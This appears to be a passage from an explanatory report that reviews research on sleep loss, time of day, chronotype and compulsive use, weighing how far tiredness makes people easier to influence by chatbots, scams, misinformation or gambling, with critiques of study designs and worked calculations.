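w = e² / (e² + a²)

where e is the typical size of the student's own error and a is the adviser's. Rested students' first guesses were wrong by 46% on average and sleepless students' by 52%. This table compares the best weights implied by those figures with the weights the students actually gave, and shows how many percentage points the revision took off their errors.

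| Adviser | Students | Weight given | Best weight by the formula | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 7th | Rested | 47% | 89% | 19.9 points |
| Ranked 7th | Sleepless | 53% | 91% | 26.9 points |
| Ranked 52nd | Rested | 22% | 41% | 8.3 points |
| Ranked 52nd | Sleepless | 34% | 47% | 4.7 points |

By this rough standard, both groups took too little advice, and the sleepless students were closer to the right amount. The good adviser helped them more than it helped the rested students, and both groups were equally accurate after the good adviser's advice. But sleep loss most clearly increased the weight students gave to the mediocre adviser (d = 0.78, against a non-significant 0.32 for the good one). That extra weight brought no visible benefit, as the sleepless students' errors fell by less than the rested students' did, although the difference was not significant.

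One reason may be how Häusser and colleagues calculated the weights. They divided the size of each revision by the gap between the first guess and the advice, ignoring the revision's direction. A student who went from 400 km to 350 km after seeing an estimate of 500 km would also score 50%, despite moving away from the advice. If tired students revised their guesses more erratically, they would appear to take more advice than they did.

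Häusser and colleagues suggest that sleepless people may take more advice because they are less confident in their own answers or because they have less self-control to resist influence, but they measured neither. Taking more advice would be a sensible way to cope with low confidence, but if the cause is reduced self-control, it would be a weakness that someone could exploit. Pay may also have contributed, because the sleepless group received €80 and the rested group €20, and the paper cites evidence that gratitude makes people take more advice.

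Even if the effect is real, it appeared with advisers who had nothing to gain from misleading anyone and whose track records the students knew. A chatbot's user usually has to judge its reliability for herself, and Häusser and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether sleep loss affects that judgement.

### When sleepless people refuse or hold back

In some situations, losing sleep seems to make people harder to win over. In *Bargaining and trust* (2010), 16 young adults played games for real money both after 36 hours awake and when rested. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. After losing sleep, participants rejected unequal offers more often, although this cost them money. In another game, they were less likely to place full trust in an anonymous partner.

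This experiment compared each participant with themselves, and a second group of 16 played twice while rested. But an experiment with 16 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about three-quarters of the standard deviation of individual changes. Published effects from experiments this small tend to be exaggerated, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The result suggests that a sleep-deprived customer who thinks a price is unfair may be more likely to walk away.

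Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021), in *Sleep and interrogation*, found that milder sleep loss made people less forthcoming. They asked one group to spend two nights going to bed two hours later and getting up two hours earlier than planned. That group slept 4.6 hours a night on average, and the other slept 6.9. Around midday the next day, participants ticked on a list the offences they had committed and described the most serious one to an interviewer. The analysis included 118 of the 143 people recruited.

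The two groups admitted to similar offences. Raters counted how many of six basic details (who, what, where, when, why and how) each person gave. The short sleepers gave 4.67 on average, about 7% fewer than the other group's 5.00 (d = 0.32). The difference was statistically significant, but the interval reported for d includes zero, so this is weak evidence. The short sleepers didn't seem to notice that they were saying less. If anything, their own estimates of how much they had told the interviewer were slightly higher than the other group's.

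This result is compatible with the false confessions if sleepless people avoid effort, although the two seem contradictory if both measure cooperation. Signing a statement ends the questioning, while remembering an offence in detail takes work. The short sleepers did report somewhat less motivation to remember, but the difference was not significant. Avoiding effort can't explain the bargaining result, since rejecting an offer is no easier than accepting it. For that result, *Bargaining and trust* suggests that emotion may influence decisions more after a night without sleep.

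### Does any of this concern persuasion?

The effect of sleep loss in these experiments depended on the kind of influence measured. The evidence on compliance includes one large effect, from a request that was easy to grant. The evidence on suggestibility, meaning how readily people take in false details, comes from small experiments and points mainly to poor memory of the original event. The results on trust conflict, because sleep-deprived people relied more on advisers whose skill they knew but trusted a stranger less with their money.

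None of the experiments tested whether arguments could change people's minds. The Escape-key statement contained an accusation but no argument for it, and the advisers gave numbers without reasons. They therefore can't show whether sleep-deprived people accept weak arguments more easily, as distracted people do.

Direct tests of sleep loss on persuasion, scams or online misinformation are scarce at best. PubMed searches found no work on sleep loss and scams published since 2023, and none on sleep loss and misinformation since mid-2024, though PubMed is a medical database and could miss studies in marketing or communication journals. *The Complex Interaction Between Sleep-Related Information, Misinformation, and Sleep Health* (2024) argues that poor sleep makes people more vulnerable to misinformation, but its support comes partly from research on memory for witnessed events, which doesn't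 show whether a tired person would believe a false health claim on first reading. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility to online fraud* (2025) tested simulated scams and found that people under time pressure were worse at telling fraudulent situations from legitimate ones. People under time pressure aren't necessarily tired, however, so this result may not apply to sleep loss.

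Even for police interviews, where the subject has attracted most attention, "there is only limited evidence", according to the abstract of a review by Krizan, Leo and Curran (2026), *How Sleep Disruption Impacts the Evidentiary Value of Statements and Confessions*. Neuroscience News reproduces the abstract in *Exhaustion Loophole*.

### From a night awake to one late hour

The woman who bought a paid plan at 1 a.m. had been awake for 18 hours, while the students in these experiments had been awake for about 24 hours or more, or had slept badly for several nights. The review by Krizan, Leo and Curran proposes benchmarks to help courts judge statements from tired people. The lowest, according to Neuroscience News, is 24 hours awake or two nights of four hours' sleep, which is far more sleep loss than staying up an hour late.

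Losing one hour of sleep might have only a small effect. In a hypothetical calculation, if each of eight missed hours multiplied the odds of signing by the same amount, one hour would multiply them by the eighth root of 4.5, or about 1.21. The share of people signing would then rise from 18% to 21%. A study would need about 2,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

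The real effect of a late hour could be smaller still. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* reports that people cope fairly well with mild fatigue when they can choose how to do a task, and that researchers don't yet know how tired people must be before they falsely admit wrongdoing. The effect could also be larger than the calculation suggests if the person was already short of sleep, or if her body clock makes 1 a.m. a particularly bad hour. The experiments can't settle this because they tested people in the daytime.

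Their results apply more directly to people who regularly sleep too little. The adolescents in the study by Lo and colleagues had spent five hours a night in bed for a week, as some students and shift workers do, and took the memory test at 2 p.m. The short sleepers whom Krizan and colleagues interviewed were also less forthcoming around midday. If lost sleep makes people easier to influence, someone who stayed up until 3 a.m. and had to be up at seven may still be affected that afternoon, when a chatbot that uses only the time of day would treat her as an ordinary daytime user.

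## Time of day and the body clock

Alertness depends on both the body clock and the time since waking. Because body clocks differ from person to person, the hour is a poor guide to alertness even among people who have slept enough. Ingram, Ay and colleagues (2016), in *Molecular insights into chronotype and time-of-day effects on decision-making*, put the gap between the clocks of morning and evening types at about three hours.

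A toy formula with invented weights shows how the two processes combine:

alertness = cos(2π(t − p)/24) − 0.1h

Here t is the time on a 24-hour clock, p is the time at which a person's body clock peaks, and h is how many hours the person has been awake. Suppose a morning type gets up at 6 a.m. and her body clock peaks at 4.30 p.m., while an evening type gets up at 9 a.m. and her body clock peaks at 7.30 p.m. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

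| Time | Morning type | Evening type |
|---|---|---|
| 9 a.m. | −0.68 | −0.92 |
| 9 p.m. | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1 a.m. | −2.51 | −1.47 |

The morning type is more alert at 9 a.m. than at 9 p.m., and the evening type is the other way round. At 1 a.m. the evening type is as alert as the morning type was at 10 p.m. But if the evening type has to get up at 6 a.m. for work, her alertness score at 1 a.m. drops to −1.77, so her alertness depends on when she wakes as well as on her body clock.

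Most young adults are neither morning nor evening types. *For Whom (and When) the Time Bell Tolls* (May, Hasher and Healey, 2023) reports questionnaire results from 23,725 Michigan State University students, of whom 31% were evening types, 62% were neutral and fewer than 8% were morning types. Among people aged 60 and over, 65% to 70% lean towards the morning. An evening message may therefore reach some students at their best time of day, when many older people are at their worst. The paper adds that time of day matters less for neutral types. However, most of the experiments it reviews compare early morning with late afternoon or evening, when few people are very sleepy.

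### Judgement at good and bad hours

Bodenhausen (1990), in *Stereotypes as Judgmental Heuristics*, predicted that people would rely more on stereotypes at hours when they are less able or willing to think carefully. According to the description of the design in McClelland (2016), *Prime Time?*, participants were randomly assigned to come at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. or 8 p.m. and judged how likely it was that a suspect was guilty of misconduct at their university. Some read that the suspect belonged to a group with a reputation for that offence. Morning types' judgements were more stereotyped in the afternoon and evening than in the morning, while evening types' judgements were more stereotyped in the morning and afternoon than in the evening.

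McClelland objects that Bodenhausen split the participants at the middle score and called the halves morning types and evening types. If they resembled the Michigan students, fewer than 16% of the "morning types" really were. McClelland concludes that such studies probably measure time of day rather than chronotype. But time of day alone can't explain why the two halves showed opposite patterns, and mislabelling people should weaken that reversal rather than create it. The result could still be a fluke. McClelland tried to follow it up by having 59 students judge suspects online at assigned times between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m., but this couldn't settle the matter because the stereotypes made no overall difference to the students' ratings of guilt.

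The wording of a choice may also matter more at hours that are bad for a person's body clock. In a 2010 experiment that McClelland describes, McElroy and Dickinson assigned people set hours, spread across the day and night, to answer a survey about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One version offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The other described the same options in terms of deaths. People usually take the safe option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths, and this tendency was stronger at their bad hours.

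In Martin and Martin's (2013) *Morningness-eveningness orientation and attitude change*, 220 people who supported voluntary euthanasia read strong or weak arguments against it at 9 a.m. or 7 p.m. Strong arguments changed attitudes more than weak ones when people read them at their better time of day, which was morning for morning types and evening for evening types. The quality of the arguments made no reliable difference at the other time. May and colleagues report that an earlier experiment by Martin and Marrington (2005) found much the same in young adults.

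This fits the elaboration likelihood model, in which people who think less are less affected by the quality of an argument. Martin and Martin found more attitude change at people's good hours, which doesn't fit the popular belief that people are easier to persuade at their bad ones. A sluggish reader of a written argument may have little to go on besides the argument itself, whereas an advertisement also has pictures. May and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults looked at an advertisement for a painkiller. Its arguments persuaded them at their good hours, but at their bad hours they responded more to details such as attractive images. Younger adults relied mainly on the arguments at both times of day.

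The closest test to the paid plan is a 2013 study by Hossain and Saini, which May and colleagues summarise. At their bad hours, young adults distinguished less between product reviews from an independent consumer magazine and reviews from the manufacturer. They were also less wary when a salesperson recommended something expensive. Both changes would help a chatbot that earns money from what it recommends. However, May and colleagues don't pool effect sizes across the studies they describe, so their review can't show how large the effect on a typical customer would be.

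### Are people more honest in the morning?

Cheating for a small gain is a failure of self-control in the sense used here, at least for people who would rather be honest. Kouchaki and Smith reported that people cheat more in the afternoon than in the morning, and attributed this "morning morality" to self-control running down over the day. But Gunia and colleagues later found that morning types cheated more in the evening and evening types cheated more in the morning, which suggests that honesty depends on a person's body clock rather than on the hour itself.

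Ingram and colleagues tested both versions on students, using puzzles on which people can overstate how many they solved. Among the 72 students who were clear morning or evening types, those tested later in the day cheated somewhat more (d of about 0.44), but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant evidence that the two types cheated more at opposite times of day.

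The researchers also estimated body clocks directly. They plucked hairs at three times, eight hours apart, and measured two genes whose activity rises and falls over the day. They classified 16 people as morning types and 8 as evening types, and the interaction between type and time of day was now significant (p = 0.04). The morning types cheated three times as much in the evening as in the morning. The evening types cheated more in the morning, but the difference was not significant.

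Measuring the body clock directly is a good idea because a questionnaire partly records habits and preferences. But Ingram and colleagues tested for the same interaction in two tasks, cheating and risk-taking, and classified people in two ways, which made four tests. If no effect existed and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about 19% of the time. A result from 24 people therefore justifies a larger study, but is too weak a basis for moving tasks that depend on honesty to the morning.

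### When the expected effect failed to appear

One of the better-designed tests of the synchrony effect found that people were no more accurate at their preferred time of day. For *Eyewitness identification performance is not affected by time-of-day optimality*, Yaremenko, Sauerland and Hope (2021) screened people beforehand to recruit real morning and evening types. In their first experiment, 102 people came once in the morning and once in the evening, after at least six hours' sleep and without caffeine. At each session they watched a film of a theft, then tried to pick out the people in it from photographs.

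When the right person was among the photographs, people chose correctly 54% of the time at their worst time of day and 43% at their best, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. In a second experiment with 324 people, time of day made no difference to accuracy. May and colleagues suggest that the brain processes faces differently, which may be true, but the synchrony effect becomes harder to test if each failed prediction leads to a new exception.

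*Examining the effects of time of day and sleep on generalization* (Tandoc, Bayda and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which people learned about families of invented satellites and then judged new ones that combined familiar parts. In the first experiment, with 30 participants, those tested in the morning applied their knowledge much better than those tested in the evening (d = 1.20). Young adults are usually at their best in the evening, so Tandoc and colleagues suggested that weaker inhibition in the morning had helped people connect separate memories. Their last three experiments did not reproduce the effect, although there was still a morning advantage when they pooled the data from the 136 people who had followed matching procedures. Many experiments on time of day are about as small as the first one.

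### Doubtful links on Italian Twitter

Social media data cover hours that most laboratory studies miss. Stockinger, Gallotti and Hausladen (2024), in *Early morning hour and evening usage habits increase misinformation-spread*, analysed 18.1 million Twitter posts about Covid-19 from Italy, published between January 2020 and August 2022. About a million linked to websites with a reliability rating. The researchers called a link "potentially disinformative" if experts had classed the site as politically biased, fake or hoax, or conspiracy or junk science. The ratings covered whole sites, so a link to an accurate article on a biased site still counted.

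They grouped users by time of posting rather than by measured chronotype, and put anyone with fewer than 240 posts into a separate group. They also estimated each group's usual waking hours as the 16 consecutive hours in which it posted most.

| Group | Busiest time | Share of doubtful links at night, compared with day | Share outside usual waking hours, compared with inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning posters | 9.30 a.m. | No significant difference | Lower |
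| Intermediate posters | Around noon | Higher | Lower |
| Evening posters | 11.15 p.m. | Higher | Lower |
| Infrequent posters | No clear peak | Higher | Higher |

Among evening posters, the share of doubtful links ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 through the day, consistently higher than in the other groups. This lasting difference between people isn't evidence that they are easier to influence at certain times, but the rise at night could be. The share peaked at 9.45 p.m. for morning posters and between 3.15 and 4.15 a.m. for everyone else, when many people would be tired.

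Three of the four groups, though, shared a smaller proportion of doubtful links at hours when they normally sleep. If tiredness were the cause, the proportion should be highest then, because people who post at those hours have usually stayed up too late or got up too early.

The morning posters' usual waking hours ran from about 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., so those still posting at 1 a.m. had probably been awake for a long time and were near the low point of their body clocks. As a group, they shared proportionally fewer doubtful links at such hours, the opposite of what we would expect if tiredness alone made people careless. The difference only just reached significance (p = 0.039), and few of them posted that late.

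The evening posters' result is weaker evidence against tiredness than it looks. Their usual waking hours ran from about 1.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m., so the time outside them was mostly morning. Their lower share in that period is largely the same finding as their higher share at night, and some of them may have slept well and got up early. The infrequent posters' result fits tiredness, but Stockinger and colleagues offer another explanation. That group mixes people with different habits, and most of its posts from the small hours may come from those who resemble evening posters.

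The shares of different kinds of link also changed in different directions. At night, links to fake or hoax sites made up a larger share among evening posters but a smaller share among morning and intermediate posters. If judgement generally weakened at night, that share should have risen in all three groups.

The share of doubtful links can also rise at night because there are fewer reliable posts. Stockinger and colleagues point out that professional news outlets post little then. During Italy's first lockdown, evening posters put out 72% more doubtful posts a day than at other times, but their posts of all kinds rose by 75%, so the average share of doubtful links fell by about 7%. Sharing a link also doesn't show that someone believes it, since people sometimes share things to annoy opponents or please friends.

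### How an average can rise when nobody changes

The explanation for the infrequent posters is a composition effect, and the same thing can happen to a company that sells through a chatbot. Suppose it has two kinds of user. Steady users accept an offer 5% of the time and susceptible users accept it 20% of the time, whatever the hour. If s is the proportion of susceptible users among those online, then

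overall acceptance = (1 − s) × 5% + s × 20%

| | Susceptible users online | Steady users accept | Susceptible users accept | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Night | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |

Acceptance rises by more than half at night, although no user is easier to persuade than at lunchtime. An analyst who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that people become less resistant at night.

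A shift from 20% to 50% is large. Sehgal and colleagues found a more realistic difference in night-time use: people with depressive symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations at night, against 9.7% for people without. If susceptible users made up a fifth of all users and kept hours like those of people with depressive symptoms, they would account for about 19% of daytime conversations and 27% of night-time ones. Overall acceptance would then rise from 7.9% in the daytime to 9.0% at night. Nobody has shown that people with depressive symptoms accept more offers, so this calculation uses only their hours. A company should therefore expect a small rise at night even if tiredness has no effect.

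A composition effect can exist alongside a real change in people's behavior. If everyone in the first example became a fifth more likely to accept at night, steady users would accept 6% of offers and susceptible users 24%, and overall acceptance would be 15%. The change in who was online would account for 4.5 of the seven percentage points of increase, and the change in people's behavior would account for the other 2.5.

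Stockinger and colleagues suggest that social networks could make sharing harder at the hours when doubtful links are most common. This makes sense if people become careless at 3.30 a.m., but if careless people are simply a larger share of the users active at that hour, the measure would miss them when they post in the afternoon.

### Separating the two explanations

The company could compare how each user responds to offers at night and during the day. In the example, this would show that steady users accept 5% of offers and susceptible users 20%, whatever the time. But people choose which nights to stay up. Someone who is usually asleep by 11 p.m. may be online at 1 a.m. because she has had bad news, and the news might affect her decision more than the hour does. Comparing each person with herself accounts for lasting differences between people, but it doesn't account for what made a particular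 night unusual.

Randomising when the message goes out solves that problem only if people see it at the assigned time. Suppose a company randomly assigns each user to receive an offer at either 2 p.m. or 1 a.m. The two groups start with the same mix of users, but most people in the 1 a.m. group are asleep. If the company counts only those who open the message straight away, the selection problem returns, because the 1 a.m. results come only from people who were awake. Counting everyone avoids this, but many people in the 1 a.m. group will then be making their decision the next morning.

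One solution is to recruit people who agree beforehand to take part at a randomly assigned hour, as Bodenhausen and McClelland did. Another is to choose users who are likely to be online at both times anyway and randomly pick which visit includes the offer, although nobody can predict visits perfectly. If the daytime acceptance rate is 8%, the company would need about 4,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9.6%. A large chatbot company could easily find that many users, but a psychology department would struggle to.

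Even a clear difference between 2 p.m. and 1 a.m. wouldn't show what caused it. To find the cause, the researchers would also need to record each person's chronotype and wake time, the device and the subject of the conversation. If the body clock is responsible, evening types should resist better at 1 a.m. than morning types who have been awake equally long. If time awake is responsible, people who got up at noon should resist better than people of the same chronotype who got up at six.

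## Late-night and compulsive use

Someone using a chatbot at 1 a.m. has to decide whether to keep chatting or go to bed, even if nobody is trying to sell her anything. She may keep chatting because she can't stop, or just because she is enjoying herself.

### Heavy use, late use and compulsive use

Compulsive use is both unwanted and harmful, so heavy or late-night use isn't necessarily compulsive. A retired man who writes detective stories with a chatbot until 2 a.m. and sleeps until ten is a heavy, late-night user, but not a compulsive one if he is happy with the arrangement. A student who chats for only 40 minutes a night may be a compulsive user if she has tried four times to stop and is too tired to study.

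A harder case is someone who has dropped her friends for a companion chatbot and says she has never been happier. Most people would say she is being harmed, but her use doesn't meet the definition of compulsive because she doesn't want to stop. If she began to want to stop, her use would become compulsive without any change in what she does. This is awkward, but without the condition that the person wants to stop, any hobby that other people disapprove of could count as a compulsion.

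It can also be hard to tell compulsive use from a freely chosen late evening. Suppose a man plans at dinner to be in bed by 11, chats until 1 a.m. and regrets it the next morning. One night isn't enough to tell whether he gave in or changed his mind. If he breaks the same plan most nights, and would accept a lock on the app if offered one at dinner, he probably prefers the earlier bedtime. A parent who stays up by choice, because those are her only free hours, would refuse the lock.

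Hours of use are a poor measure of compulsion. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who used companion chatbots at least weekly. The amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but loneliness was predicted by problematic use, measured with a questionnaire adapted from research on internet use. However, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not match young adults' own reports of being dependent. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers and companion chatbots, looks instead at what chatbot use displaces, and describes a user who was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people.

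### Going to bed later than intended

In *Bedtime procrastination*, Kroese, De Ridder and colleagues (2014) named the habit of failing to go to bed at the intended time when nothing external prevents it. Someone who stays up to watch another episode is procrastinating in this sense, unlike someone kept up by a crying baby. This is odd because people usually put off things they dislike, and *An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* points out that most people enjoy sleeping. They may be putting off the end of the evening rather than sleep itself.

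Kroese and her colleagues regard bedtime procrastination as a failure of self-regulation. In surveys, people who say they have poor self-control also report more bedtime procrastination. But these surveys compare different people, so they can't show whether a person stays up later on evenings when their self-control is low.

Kühnel, Syrek and Dreher (2018), in *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, followed 108 employees over five working days. Before going to bed, they rated statements such as "Right now, I feel like my willpower is gone". The next morning they reported whether they had gone to bed later than they wanted. Three-quarters of the variation in bedtime procrastination was between evenings for the same person, so temporary states could explain much of it.

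People procrastinated slightly less on evenings when they felt more drained (the correlation between remaining self-control and procrastination was 0.17). This accounts for only about 3% of the variation within people, but the resource model, in which low self-control keeps people up, predicts the opposite. A likely reason is that people whose minds feel unfocused at 11 p.m. are sleepy and go to bed. The timing of the questions may also have contributed. People answered just before bed, so on a late night the rating describes how they felt after the delay, not when they decided to stay up.

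Kühnel and colleagues think the body clock explains more than self-control does. The drive to stay awake peaks shortly before a person's preferred bedtime, so an evening type who goes to bed early to get up at six is trying to fall asleep when it is hardest. People with later chronotypes reported more bedtime procrastination, and their procrastination declined as the working week went on. That makes sense if short nights build up a need for sleep that eventually overcomes the clock. If people stayed up because short nights wore down their self-control, the problem should have grown worse over the week.

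The evidence for chronotype is not strong either. Its simple correlation with bedtime procrastination was 0.18, compared with −0.11 for lasting self-control, and with 108 people neither differs clearly from zero. The questionnaire also bases chronotype on when people sleep on days off, so someone who chats until 3 a.m. every Saturday would count as an evening type even if his body clock is average. *Association between Chronotype and Sleep Quality among Chinese College Students* also found more bedtime procrastination among evening types, but it surveyed students only once.

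In a commentary on *Why Don't You Go to Bed on Time?*, Kroese, Adriaanse and colleagues (2018) reply that bedtime procrastination can be a self-regulation problem even if biology contributes to it, and that treating it as one helps researchers develop remedies. This seems right, since hunger is biological too and people still try to keep to diets. But the diary result is still a problem for the view that self-control simply runs out by bedtime.

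*An Exploratory Study on Sleep Procrastination* distinguishes delaying going to bed from delaying sleep once in bed. The distinction matters for anything people use on a phone. A chatbot user can go to bed at 11, as planned, and still be typing at 1 a.m., and questions about when people went to bed would not detect that delay.

### Temptation during the day

A 2012 study by Wilhelm Hofmann, Kathleen Vohs and Roy Baumeister also examined temptation at other hours. It used experience sampling, in which a device prompts people at various moments to report what they are doing or feeling. Over a week, 205 adults reported 7,827 desires. The more often and the more recently people had resisted other desires that day, the less successful they were at resisting the next one. Desires to use media were among those they most often failed to resist.

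This pattern fits what ego depletion predicts, and it appears in ordinary life, within the same people over a day. But the temptations weren't experimentally assigned, and a bad day at home can both bring more temptations and make each one harder to resist, without the first causing the second. The finding also concerns earlier resistance rather than time of day, so it doesn't show that people give in more at night. Ego depletion predicts that someone who had little to resist during the day should still have good self-control at midnight.

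Kühnel and colleagues cite diary studies in which people procrastinated more at work on days when they felt they had less self-control. At bedtime, however, feeling drained went with less delay. Both results fit the idea that drained people avoid effort, since starting a report, unlike falling asleep, takes effort.

In another study from 2012, on lost sleep and idle browsing, David Wagner and colleagues found that Americans made more entertainment-related Google searches on the Monday after the clocks went forward than on the Mondays before and after it. In a laboratory part, students wore sleep monitors overnight and then had to watch a lecture on a computer. Those who had slept worse spent more of the lecture browsing other things.

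The search data are totals for whole areas, so they don't follow the same people, and the clock change also alters when it gets light. The laboratory part measured individuals, but it compared good sleepers with bad ones rather than assigning anyone a bad night, so a worry that kept a student awake could also have distracted her from the lecture. Both parts concern browsing the next day, when people have something else to do, so they don't show that a tired person would find it harder to put her phone down at 1 a.m.

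### Gambling at night

Gambling leaves better records than most habits because each bet has a time and an amount. Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, in *The association between gambling and financial, social, and health outcomes*, analysed the 2018 transactions of 102,195 customers of a large British bank. They took spending between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. as a sign that a customer was awake. After adjusting for age, gender and income, they found that customers whose share of spending on gambling was ten percentage points higher were awake on 11.5% more nights in the following month.

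The bank followed the same accounts over time, but this analysis doesn't compare each customer's heavy gambling months with their lighter ones, so the association could reflect lasting differences between customers. Debts could also keep a gambler awake. A night worker who buys lunch at 3 a.m. looks the same in the data as someone who can't sleep. The analysis also doesn't compare bets placed at night with bets placed by day, so it can't show that night-time gambling does more harm.

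*That's what you get for waking up in Vegas* (Thorne, Browne and colleagues, 2019) made the missing comparison on a small scale, using six days of online diaries from 132 people who regularly gambled and drank. Those who gambled more on average also slept less (a correlation of −0.20). But the link largely disappeared when the study compared each person's daily figures with that person's own average. People did not sleep reliably less than usual on days when they gambled more than usual.

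Thorne and colleagues conclude that lasting traits explain why heavy gamblers sleep less. But their six-day diary was too short to detect a weak daily effect. It also recorded only total gambling time, so an hour at lunchtime counted the same as an hour at 2 a.m.

The most direct evidence on late gambling comes from Hamel, Bastien and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep or Play Online Poker?*. They followed 23 online poker players for about four weeks and compared sessions that ended at least 16 hours after the player woke up with sessions that ended sooner. They chose 16 hours because earlier research had found that performance starts to decline around then. In the late sessions, players reported more tilt, a temporary loss of control in which anger or frustration takes over. They also lost more money, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and played about 40% more hands. They did not report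 taking more risks or thinking less clearly. Alcohol doesn't explain the difference, since players drank in about 30% of both kinds of session.

The way Hamel and colleagues sorted the sessions could produce much of what looks like a window of susceptibility, even though the analysis took account of which player each session belonged to. Suppose a player who woke at 8 a.m. sits down at 10 p.m. If he wins and goes to bed at 11.30, the session counts as rested. If he loses, gets angry and chases his losses until 1 a.m., it counts as sleep-deprived. Losing would then have caused the late finish. Long sessions are also more likely to run past the cutoff for sleep deprivation, which could explain the extra hands, and a player who usually loses will lose more if he plays more hands. Sorting sessions by start time would have reduced this problem.

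The sample was also unusual. All but one of the players were men, and the researchers only accepted people who already played while short of sleep at least once a week. People who found that they played badly late at night may have stopped doing it, and so would not have qualified.

Laboratory studies avoid the sorting problem by keeping people awake. Thorne and colleagues reported that people who had learned to choose the profitable decks in a card game went back to the unprofitable ones after a night without sleep, and recovered once they had slept. However, the sleep-deprived participants had been awake for at least 23 hours, and they were choosing cards in an experiment rather than deciding whether to stop.

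### What chatbot logs show by the hour

The Copilot data cover far more people than the gambling studies but show less about each person. Microsoft's *It's About Time* drew a fresh random sample of about 144,000 conversations a day from January to September 2025 and used a program to label each one by topic. It did not follow the same people from day to night. On phones, health was the most common topic at every hour. Entertainment ranked high in the evening and late at night but dropped during working hours, and religion and philosophy rose in the rankings from the middle of the night until dawn.

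A topic can rise in a ranking even when it comes up less often. In an invented example, users have 1,000 conversations an hour by day, including 60 about programming and 20 about philosophy. At night they have 200 an hour, including five about programming and eight about philosophy. Philosophy now ranks above programming, although the number of conversations about it has fallen by more than half. Some of the change could also occur because the mix of users is different at night. The report calls this period "the introspective night", but rankings can't show that anyone becomes more introspective after dark.

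Researchers also can't tell from the logs whether a user wanted to stop. Someone discussing God at 3 a.m. may be a night nurse on her break, or may have promised herself at midnight that she would go to sleep. The ChatGPT histories that Sehgal and colleagues collected do track individuals, so researchers could use such data to compare a person's late nights with her earlier evenings, but they would still have to ask her when she had meant to stop.

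### What 334 Reddit entries can show

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The entries came from a search of 14 forums for posts about chatbots and addiction, made between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, along with up to three of the most popular comments on each post.

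They found three types. In escapist roleplay (125 entries), people become absorbed in fictional worlds they build with a chatbot. In pseudosocial companionship (86), they become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole (13), they can't stop asking questions about a subject. The other 110 entries had no identified type. Shen and colleagues think the three types share a cause, which they call the AI genie: users can get exactly what they want, without limit and with hardly any effort.

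They also coded the symptoms people described, mostly using a standard list from research on behavioural addiction. At least one symptom appeared in 197 entries.

| Symptom | Meaning | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The chatbot dominates thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict | Use interferes with other activities | 63 | 32% |
| Emotional dysregulation | Difficulty managing feelings | 47 | 24% |
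| Relapse | Unable to cut down | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | Feeling bad when unable to use it | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | Using it for a thrill or a change of mood | 28 | 14% |
| Cognitive change | Changes in mental abilities, such as writing | 24 | 12% |

Relapse and conflict are the codes closest to the two parts of compulsive use. Only 45 of the 334 entries (13%) mention relapse, so at most 45 can mention both. Many of the people who wrote the other entries may have had the same problems without mentioning them. Still, the 334 entries shouldn't be counted as 334 cases of compulsive use. Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis, and Shen and colleagues cite critics who think there is too little evidence of real impairment to justify the term.

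Sleep loss is not one of the coded symptoms, so the study doesn't show how many people experienced it, but sleep does come up in two of the longer accounts. One person spent whole nights talking to chatbots, sometimes until early morning with work a few hours later. Another often promised to stop for the night, then realised that hours had gone by. The second person planned to stop, failed to and regretted it, which usage logs would not record. In *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, an article from the researchers' university, UBC, Shen says that replacing sleep with chatbot use is one sign that users should pause and check in with themselves or someone they trust.

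These entries can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for people who were already writing about addiction. Someone who roleplays every night and is content has no reason to post on a forum for people who want to quit. Choosing the most popular comments may also have favoured dramatic stories or widely shared opinions. The entries also can't show that chatbots caused the trouble, since many people described loneliness or a long history of excessive daydreaming. They do show that some people want to stop and feel they can't, which is reason enough to measure the problem properly.

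### Use that causes the lost sleep

Fatigue may be a result of late-night use as well as a reason people find it hard to stop. A user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) admits they sometimes spend too much time at night talking to a character "when I should be ...". Hamel and colleagues cite a French survey of 4,042 people in which nearly half of online poker players said the game cut into their sleep.

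Clinical research often doesn't establish whether compulsive behavior causes poor sleep or poor sleep causes compulsive behavior. *Gambling Disorder as a Behaviorally Driven Systemic Medical Condition*, a review, describes an American survey in which 67.7% of people with pathological gambling had at least one sleep complaint. After adjustment for age and psychiatric disorders, their odds of having one were 3.44 times those of people without a gambling problem (interval 1.54 to 7.71). Gambling at night or worrying about debts could keep people awake, but people who already sleep badly might also gamble because they are up.

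Hamel and colleagues also tested whether late play affected poker players' sleep by comparing nights when a player had a session in the two hours before bed with other nights. After late sessions, players did not go to bed later or sleep less, and they fell asleep slightly faster. This is some evidence against a simple effect of late play on sleep, though the players were experienced and used to playing late. Tilt seemed to matter more than timing. After sessions with more tilt, players went to bed later and slept less, even if the session had ended well before bedtime. An upsetting chatbot conversation might therefore reduce sleep more than a long one, but the study did not examine chatbot use.

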